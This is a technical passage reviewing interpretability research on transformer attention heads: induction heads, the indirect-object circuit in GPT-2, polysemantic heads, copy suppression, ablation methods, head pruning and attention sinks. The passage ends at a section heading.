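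Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the output of one head enters the keys of another. Heads can also compose through their queries or values. To test the account, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the correct positions. They also examined the weights directly and found that those of every induction head both matched and copied tokens, as the theory requires. A later correction to the paper fixed a bug in the software behind its diagram of which heads compose. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

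The induction head's attention pattern is informative about its function. The previous-token head's pattern shows only that the head attends one position back, not that the induction head depends on its output to find repeated text. Repeating earlier sequences is a recognizable function, but it involves at least two heads in different layers, so it is unclear what to count as the module.

### Induction heads in training and in larger models

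Olsson and colleagues asked how much of a model's in-context learning depends on induction heads. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because it has seen more of the text. They measured it as the difference between the model's average loss (its prediction error) at the 50th token and at the 500th. To find induction heads in models too large to reverse engineer, they defined them by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's score.

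"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed snapshots of 34 models taken during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, in most cases after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which was only 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. In-context learning rose at the same time, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as it does early on. The change produced a visible bump in the overall training curve. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" after an earlier mention. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

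This is a very clear case of what Fodor called characteristic development. But two things that appear together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues themselves suggested that models might learn at this point how to compose heads in general, which would produce both induction heads and other useful mechanisms. They also had only 15 snapshots for the large models, so the timing in those models is approximate.

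The researchers therefore changed the architecture to let each head mix the current token's key with the previous token's key, in a proportion learned during training. This makes a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads because they have no earlier layer to shift the keys, but with this change they acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. The experiment is good evidence that shifted keys are what small models had been missing, though it does not show that large models use them for everything.

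The strongest evidence came from ablation. In small models without feed-forward networks, almost all in-context learning disappeared when the researchers removed the induction heads. They considered the evidence only suggestive for small models with feed-forward networks, where in-context learning could also arise from interactions between attention and feed-forward layers. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, so the case there rested on timing, similarity to small models, and examples such as the translation head, which also copied random sequences and so met the definition of an induction head.

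In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that its parameters stay within a 19-dimensional space during training, and observed that 3 of these dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. Their theory explains why an induction head appears abruptly in a toy setting, but it doesn't settle how much a large model relies on such heads.

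*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the sort of ablation that Olsson and colleagues lacked, in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models had to learn to predict synthetic token sequences from context. When the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so it is unlikely that the damage came merely from the number of heads removed. But the task is close to what induction heads do by definition, which makes a strong effect less surprising than it would be on ordinary text.

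### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues applied the whole procedure to an ordinary language task in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to complete the sentence with the name that isn't repeated. Over 100,000 such sentences, it scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 points on average.

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. They used path patching to identify three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly raised the correct name's score relative to the other name's. At the final "to", these heads attended mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its score. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the vector at each name in a set of sentences and calculated what the heads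 would write if they attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers therefore called them name-mover heads.

But why do they attend to "Mary" and not to "John"? Patching the routes into their queries led to four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject", here John). When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Working back again from these, they found the heads that detect the repetition. The complete circuit has 26 heads. (The abstract in the conference listing of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28, but the 26 in the paper match its own list.)

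| Type of head | Number | Where it acts | What it reads from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Records that "went" follows "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Sends much the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
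| Name-mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

The negative name-mover heads seem odd because they work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty when it is wrong. Their attention patterns are indistinguishable from those of name movers, since both attend to "Mary", and they differ only in what they write.

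The S-inhibition heads show even more clearly that an attention pattern can mislead about what a head does. They attend to the second "John", but they mainly pass on the position of the first, which they don't attend to. Patching in their outputs from altered sentences separated this position signal from a second signal for the name itself. With both signals intact, the logit difference was 3.55. Reversing the name signal reduced it to 1.77, while reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Reversing both reduced it to −3.16. The heads get the position from the duplicate-token and induction heads, which have already written it at the second "John".

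The circuit's induction heads match and copy tokens on repeated random sequences, as the standard definition requires, but in this task their output unexpectedly marks a position. The definition therefore does not fully describe what an induction head contributes.

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit's faithfulness by replacing every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with unrelated names, then comparing the result with the full model. The logit difference was within 0.46 of the original 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance, though it includes only 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1, even though those heads affect the answer, which shows that a circuit can be faithful but incomplete.

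Their test of completeness removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the two should give similar results whichever heads are removed. They did when the researchers removed random selections of heads or whole types, such as all the name movers. But a search for the most damaging selections found some for which the two differed by up to 3.09 points, or 87% of the original logit difference. These selections mixed heads of several types, and nobody could say what they had in common. The circuit therefore describes well how the model normally completes these sentences, but it omits parts that matter when others are removed.

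It also covers only attention. The researchers left the feed-forward networks running throughout, and when they removed all but the first layer's, the model could no longer do the task. A preliminary analysis of the larger GPT-2 medium again found that only a few heads directly affected the scores, but some of these attended to neither name.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating the correct name should make it more likely to choose the wrong one. They inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives the gift. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that mentioned John instead had no such effect, so the extra length was not the cause. The researchers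 admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. Even so, a description of heads is more useful if it predicts new errors as well as fitting the sentences it was based on.

### Retrieval heads and function-vector heads

Researchers have since named types of head in much larger models. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identifies heads that copy a fact out of a long document. In the test, the model answers a question about a short statement, the needle, hidden in a large amount of irrelevant text. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains how to score the heads. When the model writes a token of its answer, a head counts as retrieving that token if the position it attends to most strongly contains the same token. The retrieval score is the proportion of the needle that the head retrieves, averaged over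 many tests. If the needle has ten tokens and the head retrieves seven, it scores 0.7 on that test.

This score combines an attention pattern with the model's output, which makes it stricter than a pattern alone. It still doesn't show that the head caused the output, since a head could attend to the right token while others did the copying. Retrieval heads are interesting as candidate specialists because they seem to stay the same even when further training changes a model's behavior considerably. A version of LLaMA2 7B with further training on long texts used the same retrieval heads as the original model, and the chat version of Qwen used the same ones as its base model.

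Copying can't explain everything models learn from a prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should answer "small", which isn't in the prompt. One possible explanation is function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task, here something like "give the opposite". Later layers then apply the task to the new word.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in models that included GPT-2 and the Pythia series, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They concluded from ablations that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Olsson and colleagues measured something different, which may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. They deliberately measured the general fall in loss over the course of a text, where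 repeated names and phrases matter a great deal, rather than performance on particular tasks. Induction heads could account for much of the fall in loss, and function-vector heads for much of the task performance. Results from small models no longer look like a safe basis for claiming that induction heads are behind most in-context learning of every sort.

Yin and Steinhardt also describe the two types as "distinct but correlated", and report that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads during training. The same head can therefore fit one description early in training and the other later.

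### Content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used patching to classify heads by the kind of change they respond to. They gave people and language models everyday problems, such as whether a painting that is north of Ali is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. For each problem they wrote three variants that changed a relevant relation ("north" to "south") and three that changed an irrelevant detail ("painting" to "mountain"). They then patched each head separately with its activity on the variants. They classified a head as abstraction-sensitive if patching from the relation variants affected the model's answer more, and as content-sensitive if patching from the detail variants did.

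The researchers then removed increasing numbers of the most sensitive heads of each type from gemma-4-12b and measured how well the model's answers still matched people's. Removing content-sensitive heads quickly made the match worse, much more than removing random heads did. The researchers say that removing abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than removing random ones, though their regression estimates for the two were about equal. The combined results for 15 models were similar.

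The outcome here is agreement with people's answers rather than accuracy. With two options to choose from, people were correct only 71% of the time and gemma-4-12b only 61%. The effect on accuracy went in the same direction, but the evidence for it was weaker. The control may also be flawed. The content-sensitive heads tended to lie in earlier layers than the abstraction-sensitive ones, and removing an early head affects all later layers. Random heads from the same layers would have made a fairer comparison.

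If the result holds up, it is a reason not to name a specialist by what it responds to. The abstraction-sensitive heads responded to relations such as "north of", and patching them changed the model's answers, but removing them affected its human-like answers no more than removing heads at random. Without the removal test, a researcher might well have called them the model's specialists in spatial and causal reasoning.

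## Checking whether a head does the same job everywhere

Researchers usually name a head after the task in which they found it. Wang and colleagues found the name-mover heads in sentences where the answer is always a name, and such sentences can't show whether the heads move only names. A head may also do something unrelated on other text, nearly all of which looks nothing like the test sentences. To check, researchers can examine the head on a broad sample of text, give the model a different task, move or reword the part of the sentence the head responds to, or look for similar heads in other models.

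### Several jobs in one head

One small model with four attention layers and no feed-forward networks has a head that does at least three jobs. Depending on the text, it attends to the last few tokens, acts as an induction head, or attends from the indentation of one line of code to an earlier, deeper indentation. All three jobs affect the model's predictions. At the position where the head would have acted as an induction head, researchers made it attend only to the start of the text. The share of prompts for which the model ranked the right token first fell from 93% to 25%. The same change at an indentation reduced the share from 100% to 4%.

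Much larger models have such heads too. Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's models, has an early-layer head that helps to work out the length of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined this head on a broad sample of text and found two more patterns. The model splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also attends between the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each of the three patterns, so the patterns are probably different jobs. A stronger test would be to divide the head into three simpler heads that together reproduce its output, which nobody has done. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head unexpectedly attended strongly only for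 years from 1000 to 1986.

A controlled test of another head in the same model gave a misleading picture of what the head does. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are all in one country when one of them is not. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others, which alone would suggest that it picks out the odd one. But some of the ordinary texts on which it was most active had nothing to do with places, and others mentioned only places from the same region. The researchers concluded that they had isolated only part of what the head does, even with places.

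A few hand-picked heads can't show how common this is. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, known as features, and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them. Ideally, each feature has one recognizable meaning, such as "the current sentence is a question". The researchers trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of its 12 heads, placed end to end. The direction $d_i$ of feature $i$ therefore consists of 12 slices, one for each head, and the share of the feature that belongs to head $k$ is

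$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

where $\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert$ is the length of the slice for head $k$. If a feature's slices have lengths of 0.8 for one head, 0.6 for another and zero for the rest, the shares are 57% and 43%.

For each head, Kissane and colleagues looked at the texts that activated the ten features with the largest shares. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads were polysemantic. Features in the first four layers mostly concerned particular tokens and pairs of tokens, while those in the middle layers concerned more abstract categories, such as families of related verbs.

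The estimate depends on human judgement about which features are related, and ten features are too few to prove that the remaining heads do only one thing. The estimate may also be too high because, as Luger and colleagues point out, dictionaries of this kind tend to split a single behaviour, such as copying, into many features. For example, an induction head can copy any word, but the autoencoders found hundreds of separate features of the form "this particular word comes next by induction". A person can recognise such features as one behaviour only if the common operation is apparent from the examples.

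There is also a theoretical reason to expect heads with several jobs. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asked how many relations an attention layer can store in its queries and keys, where a relation means that one particular token should attend to another. In an idealized layer with $m$ tokens and $m'$ relations, the combined width of all the heads' keys must grow at least in proportion to

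$$\frac{m'}{d_{\text{model}}} \log \frac{m^2}{m'}$$

where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the residual stream. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the tokens' vectors overlap, and relations in the same head interfere with each other. According to Adler, this is why many narrow heads can store more relations than a few wide ones with the same total width. Each head may still have to store a large number, and nothing in the theory requires them to have anything in common.

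### One operation on many kinds of text

One of the negative name-mover heads, which lower the score of the correct name, is in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Copy Suppression*, using a large collection of web text similar to the model's training data. They found that it does much the same thing to words of every kind. For example, when the text so far is "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model raise the score of "love" because the word has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

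To measure how much of the head's effect this description covers, they built a stripped-down version of the head that can do nothing else. It reads only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model, at that point, considers most likely to come next. From each of these, it can only lower that token's own score. They then compared how far the model's predictions moved from the original in two cases:

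$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the average change when a constant average replaces the head's direct contribution to the scores, and $D_{\text{stripped}}$ is the change when the simplified version replaces it instead. The share explained was 76.9%, but the description doesn't predict how strongly the head will act in a given context. Measuring the share explained is still a much harder test than naming a head from examples, because everything the description leaves out lowers that share.

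The same head also stands out on repeated random tokens, where it lowers the score of the token that would continue the repetition. Olsson and colleagues had classed heads that do this as a separate type, but copy suppression would explain both behaviours. In GPT-2 medium, McDougall and colleagues' test of how heads match tokens identified two of the three heads with the strongest effect against the correct name. They found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models and do not claim to understand the mechanism in larger models.

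*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) uses path patching to compare GPT-2 medium's circuits for two tasks, completing the indirect-object sentences and answering questions about coloured objects. In the second task, the model reads that a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on the table, and has to say what colour the pencil is. Of the 32 heads that ranked among the most important for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two.

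The heads that copy the answer were largely the same in both tasks, so the "name movers" also move colours. The tasks differed mainly in how these heads find the right word. In the indirect-object task, S-inhibition heads direct their attention away from the repeated name. In the colour task, three other heads, which the researchers call content gatherers, pass on which object the question is about. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and didn't help. GPT-2 medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time.

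Merullo and colleagues then forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, but this gain is limited evidence because the researchers used the known answer to choose which colours to suppress. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours, as the indirect-object circuit predicts, although nobody had altered them directly. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works for colours as well as names.

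The two tasks are still fairly similar, because both require the model to choose one of several words and repeat it. Merullo and colleagues note that a circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 small has essentially nothing in common with the indirect-object circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews this and later work, including a study by Nainani and colleagues in which the indirect-object circuit survived changes to the prompt but gained extra connections. It concludes that researchers should not assume either that a circuit will be reused in a new setting or that it won't. In its own experiments, heads selected on symbolic problems also affected answers to problems in ordinary language. But both kinds of problem ended in "yes" or "no", so the heads might have helped produce the answer rather than weigh the evidence. A shared answer format may also confound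 Merullo and colleagues' comparison.

### Changing the position and the wording

A head may respond to useful information only when that information is in a certain position. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested this with ambiguous words such as "lamb", which is food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how closely related the meanings of such words were in 504 pairs of sentences. Rivière and Trott measured how well the distance between a model's two vectors for the word accounted for these ratings. They tracked this score across published snapshots from many stages of the Pythia models' training. At the end of training, the distances accounted for 15% of the variation in the ratings in the model with 14 million parameters (14M) and 52% in the one with 410 million (410M).

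They then looked for heads whose attention from the ambiguous word to the cue, such as "marinated", increased as the score improved. In the original sentences the cue always came directly before the noun, so a head that just attends to the previous token would also have met this criterion. To rule this out, they inserted words between the cue and the noun, and in other sentences they used a verb as the cue. These were the results for three heads at the end of training (3.2 means head 2 in layer 3).

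| Example | 14M, head 3.2 | 14M, head 3.1 | 410M, head 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "friendly lamb" | Attends to the cue | Attends to the cue | Attends to the cue |
| "friendly sort of lamb" | Attends mainly to "of" | Attends to the cue | Attends to the cue |
| "polished the case" | Not among the heads that attend to the cue | Not among the heads that attend to the cue | Attends to the cue |

Head 3.2 therefore depends heavily on position, even though it attended more to the cues than to previous tokens in general. In the 14M model, different sets of heads attended to verb cues and noun cues. Several heads in the 410M model attended to cues across all these changes, though some preferred one part of speech.

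To test what the heads contribute, the researchers set the heads' query and key matrices to zero, so that the heads no longer selected positions by content. In 14M, this lowered the score by about 0.03 more than doing the same to other heads in that layer, a large difference given the full score of 0.15. In 410M, the extra drop was only 0.001 on average, and there was none in the layer with the best score. The heads with the most general attention patterns thus mattered least individually, perhaps because other heads in the larger model do similar work.

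Rivière and Trott ablated heads only on the original sentences, so their results show that some heads *attend* to cues under many conditions, but not that those heads *contribute* under the same conditions. It is also unclear whether the heads have anything to do with ambiguity, since a head that attends from "lamb" to "marinated" might do the same from "pork", which isn't ambiguous.

Nine other training runs of the 14M model used different random starting parameters. The models improved at about the same stage, but the head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in roughly half the runs and in layer 4 in the others. Researchers comparing models therefore have to match heads by function, since the same job can end up in a different layer.

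### Roles that depend on other heads

The tests so far change only the text. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, also changed which other heads were active. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted all the gates together to make the model predict the correct text in a task as well as possible. A head with no effect on the task could end up with any gate value, so they fitted the gates once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0. A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays high even under pressure towards 0, "interfering" if its gate stays low even under pressure towards 1, and "irrelevant" if its gate ends up high or low depending on the pressure.

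Nam and colleagues repeated this ten times for each task in four Llama 3 models, each time with a different random seed. In the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, few heads were facilitating every time, but most were at least once:

| Task | Heads facilitating in all ten runs | Heads facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
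| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

The researchers conclude that a model contains several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on the other heads. Suppose heads A and B can both carry out the same step. When gates are pushed to close, one run may keep A's gate open and close B's, while another does the reverse, so each head is facilitating in some runs and irrelevant in others. A may still compute the same thing in every run, because "role" here means a head's effect on the task, and a head can copy words in exactly the same way whether or not the task depends on it.

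Part of the contrast may also be chance. On the syntax tasks, about a quarter of heads were facilitating in a typical run. If a new random quarter had been facilitating each time, about 95% of heads would have qualified at least once in ten runs, and almost none in all ten. The actual figures are closer to this than to the same quarter qualifying in every run. The result is good evidence against fixed roles on the syntax tasks, but weaker evidence against them in mathematics, where many more heads were needed in every run.

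Groups of heads gave clearer results. Nam and colleagues searched for gates on heads that would stop a model from working out a task from examples but let it follow written instructions for the same task. They fitted the gates on five simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms, and tested them on a sixth. On the sixth task, accuracy with examples fell to zero, while accuracy with instructions often stayed close to normal. Gates fitted for the opposite purpose generally had the opposite effect. This is a double dissociation, and testing on a new task makes it more convincing, but how cleanly the two abilities separated varied by task. When the researchers suppressed learning from examples, accuracy at forming plurals from instructions also dropped, from 98% to 21%.

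### Operation or subject

The mover heads that copy both names and colours specialize in an *operation*, a way of transforming input regardless of its subject. A head that responded only to names, whatever it did with them, would specialize in a *subject*. To tell these apart, researchers have to vary one and hold the other constant. Merullo and colleagues kept the operation and changed the subject from names to colours. The reverse test would use sentences that contain names but require no copying.

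Most of the evidence for consistent heads concerns the operations they perform. Copy suppression, for example, applies to nearly the whole vocabulary. When McDougall and colleagues calculated the output of the head they studied after it attended to a single token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 85% of cases. A test for preferred subjects could easily miss this head's specialization, although the head is among the best understood in any language model.

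Global workspace theory doesn't require specialists to specialize in a subject. Baars's examples include syntax systems and planning systems, which handle sentences and plans on any subject. Schwitzgebel's example, a process that retrieves the names of ancient Chinese philosophers, specializes in both an operation and a subject. A head that specializes in an operation can therefore qualify as a specialist, provided the operation is recognizable and most other heads do something else.

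Any head can be said to have only one job, though, if the description is vague enough. Claude Haiku 3.5 has a head that researchers first noticed for helping to answer multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found that on ordinary text it copies whatever content the model has marked as relevant, whether in a dialogue or in a list of examples. Their best guess is that this is a single job, but they admit that their description is too imprecise to test against every example. McDougall and colleagues' 76.9% is more persuasive because their description of copy suppression is precise enough to be proved wrong. When a head has no apparent job, it is hard to tell whether it has several or shares one with other heads because, as *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out, nobody knows a language model's underlying computations in advance.

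One could object that copying heads are more like the wiring between specialists than like specialists, because they move information that other parts have produced, whereas Baars's specialists contribute something of their own. This objection is reasonable for previous-token heads, which pass on whatever is one position back. It is less convincing for the copy-suppression head, which does a very small but recognizable job by combining what the model is about to predict with what has already appeared in the text and changing the prediction accordingly.

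## Removing heads and reading the result

A head can do a recognizable job without affecting the model's predictions. Ablation tests whether removing the head changes them. Large effects are fairly easy to interpret, but researchers mostly find small ones, which are much harder to interpret because they can have several causes.

### What to put in the head's place

A layer adds up the outputs of all its heads, so removing a head means replacing its output with another vector. The simplest choice is a vector of zeros, but Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value. Suppose one number in a head's output varies between 4 and 6 on ordinary text. Setting it to 0 removes the variation, which carries the information, but also the constant value of about 5 that later layers have learned to rely on. The resulting damage may have little to do with the head's job.

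Mean ablation inserts the head's average output, here 5, so it removes only what varies across the texts used to compute that average. In the indirect-object sentences, one name always appears twice, so an average over those sentences would still carry the signal that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

Resample ablation is activation patching that replaces a head's output with its output on another text. The inserted vector is one the head really produces, but it carries information from the other text, so the result varies with the replacement. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts to reduce this noise.

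The choice of ablation method can reverse the result. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M using all three methods. Replacing its output with zeros sometimes raised the score of the correct token, even though the head normally raises that score. They recommend avoiding zero ablation because it changes the length of the residual stream vector the most.

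### One at a time or together

Suppose a feed-forward network in a late layer adds 3 points to the correct token's score whenever it receives a certain signal at a strength of 1 or more. Heads A and B each write the signal at strength 1, and head C writes nothing useful.

| Heads removed | Strength of the signal | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
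| A and C | 1 | 3 |
| B and C | 1 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

All three heads look equally useless when removed one at a time. Only removing A and B together shows that those two do something. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which heads to remove together, and even GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible groups of three. Researchers therefore usually rank the heads by estimated importance and remove them starting with the lowest-ranked. This is called pruning, and it is usually done to make a model smaller and faster.

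Removing heads without retraining the model tests the original network. If the model is retrained, its remaining parts can learn to do what the removed heads did, so the result shows how many heads a model *needs* for a task, which may be far fewer than the original model used.

### The 2019 experiments

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads in two trained models without retraining them. One was an English-to-French translation model, with an encoder that processed the English sentence and a decoder that generated the French one. Some of its heads attended within the English sentence, some within the French sentence, and some from the French to the English. The other model was BERT, with 144 heads, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

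"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" first reports the effect of removing each of a translation model's 96 encoder heads, one at a time. Only 8 removals significantly changed the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, and 4 of those improved it. The full model scored 36.05, and the largest loss from any single removal was 0.53. With 96 tests and a significance threshold of 1%, about one significant result would be expected by chance.

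Next they removed every head in a layer except the best one. For most layers this barely lowered the score, but for the last layer that attends from French to English, the score fell by 13.56 points. This test was generous because they had picked the best head using the same sentences they tested it on. When they picked it using separate sentences, the score changed significantly for half of the translation model's layers, though still for none of BERT's.

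When Michel and colleagues pruned heads throughout the network, they could remove only about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. Removing heads one at a time had made them look much more dispensable than they were as a group. The encoder heads were still among the more dispensable, since the model scored around 30 with a fifth of them left.

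Heads that mattered on one set of test sentences tended to matter on a second set from a different source. In a smaller translation model, the heads were about equally important after the first two passes through the training data, but from the tenth pass on, up to 40% of them could be removed while the model kept 85–90% of its score. Training therefore produces the difference between important and unimportant heads.

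Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, wanted to know what the surviving heads do. They used translation models with 48 encoder heads and gave each head a gate $g_i$, much as Nam and colleagues did later. They then continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$\text{objective} = \text{translation loss} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

The sum is the expected number of heads still in use, so a larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. Unlike Nam and colleagues, Voita and colleagues let the encoder's weights change. They fixed only the decoder's weights, so that the decoder could not take over the encoder's functions.

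In English-to-Russian translation, keeping 10 of the 48 encoder heads was enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, keeping 4 heads was enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU.

Before pruning, the researchers had identified three kinds of heads. Positional heads gave their highest weight to a directly neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads connected words such as a verb and its object more often than guessing the most common distance between them did. The best head for verbs and objects was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for guessing. The third kind was a single head in the first layer that attended to the rarest word in the sentence. When pruning had left the subtitle model with 17 encoder heads, all these functions were still present, and heads with recognizable functions were pruned last.

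This is good evidence that the functions matter for translation, but weaker evidence about the pruned heads, because the encoder kept learning while its gates closed. Voita and colleagues saw functions "drift" to the remaining heads, and some positional heads began to track syntax as well. A pruned head may have performed a useful function that a remaining head then took over.

They also trained models from scratch with as few heads as the pruned models. The full model scored 29.6. A model pruned from 144 heads of all kinds to 26 scored 28.90, and one that had only those 26 from the start scored 28.41. Extra heads may therefore help a model learn useful functions even if the finished model can do without them.

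A model can have both specialized and surplus heads. In the toy model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), about one head per hidden feature of the data is enough, so a model with eight heads could lose about three if the data had five features. Adler's theory of how many relations a layer can store also predicts that heads specialize and that some can be removed safely.

### Heads that attend to the first token

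In large language models, many heads put most of their attention weight on the first token, usually a meaningless marker that opens every text. A head's weights must sum to one even when it finds no match, so the first token serves as a default. Researchers call a token that collects such weight an attention sink. The surplus heads in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* also had to attend to irrelevant tokens, but did so less when a modified softmax let their weights shrink.

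Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, gave each head a sink score, the average weight it places on the first token. They removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing a high-scoring head rarely changed accuracy, but removing a low-scoring one sometimes reduced it, most visibly in Gemma-3-4B, which has 272 heads while the other two models have over a thousand each. High-scoring heads were concentrated in the deeper layers, where other researchers had already found that pruning does little harm.

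Sok and colleagues next removed many heads at once, beginning with the highest scores, without retraining or rescaling the model.

| Model | Pruning ratio | Average accuracy on eight tests | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 59.7% → 59.4% | 10.21 → 11.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 70.1% → 69.0% | 17.31 → 19.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 74.1% → 71.1% | 10.18 → 13.61 |
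| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 65.3% → 52.4% | 7.71 → 20.55 |

The first two rows support the idea that many of these heads do very little, but the last row doesn't. Llama's perplexity rose so much that the model typically gave the correct next token 2.7 times less probability than before. Its MMLU accuracy fell by almost 13 points, although removing such heads one at a time had made almost no difference. Multiple-choice accuracy is also an insensitive measure, because it depends only on which option scores highest, and a model can become much worse at predicting text before that changes.

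There are two further reasons not to treat every sink head as idle. Sok and colleagues define sink heads partly by the small effect of removing them, so their redundancy is partly built into the definition. The sink score is also an average, so a head with a high score could still do important work in a few places. An induction head, for example, has no earlier match to attend to until something in the text repeats, so it could attend to the first token nearly everywhere else.

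The first token itself also matters. Sok and colleagues cite Barbero and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained with the opening marker performed substantially worse without it.

### When other parts make up for a missing head

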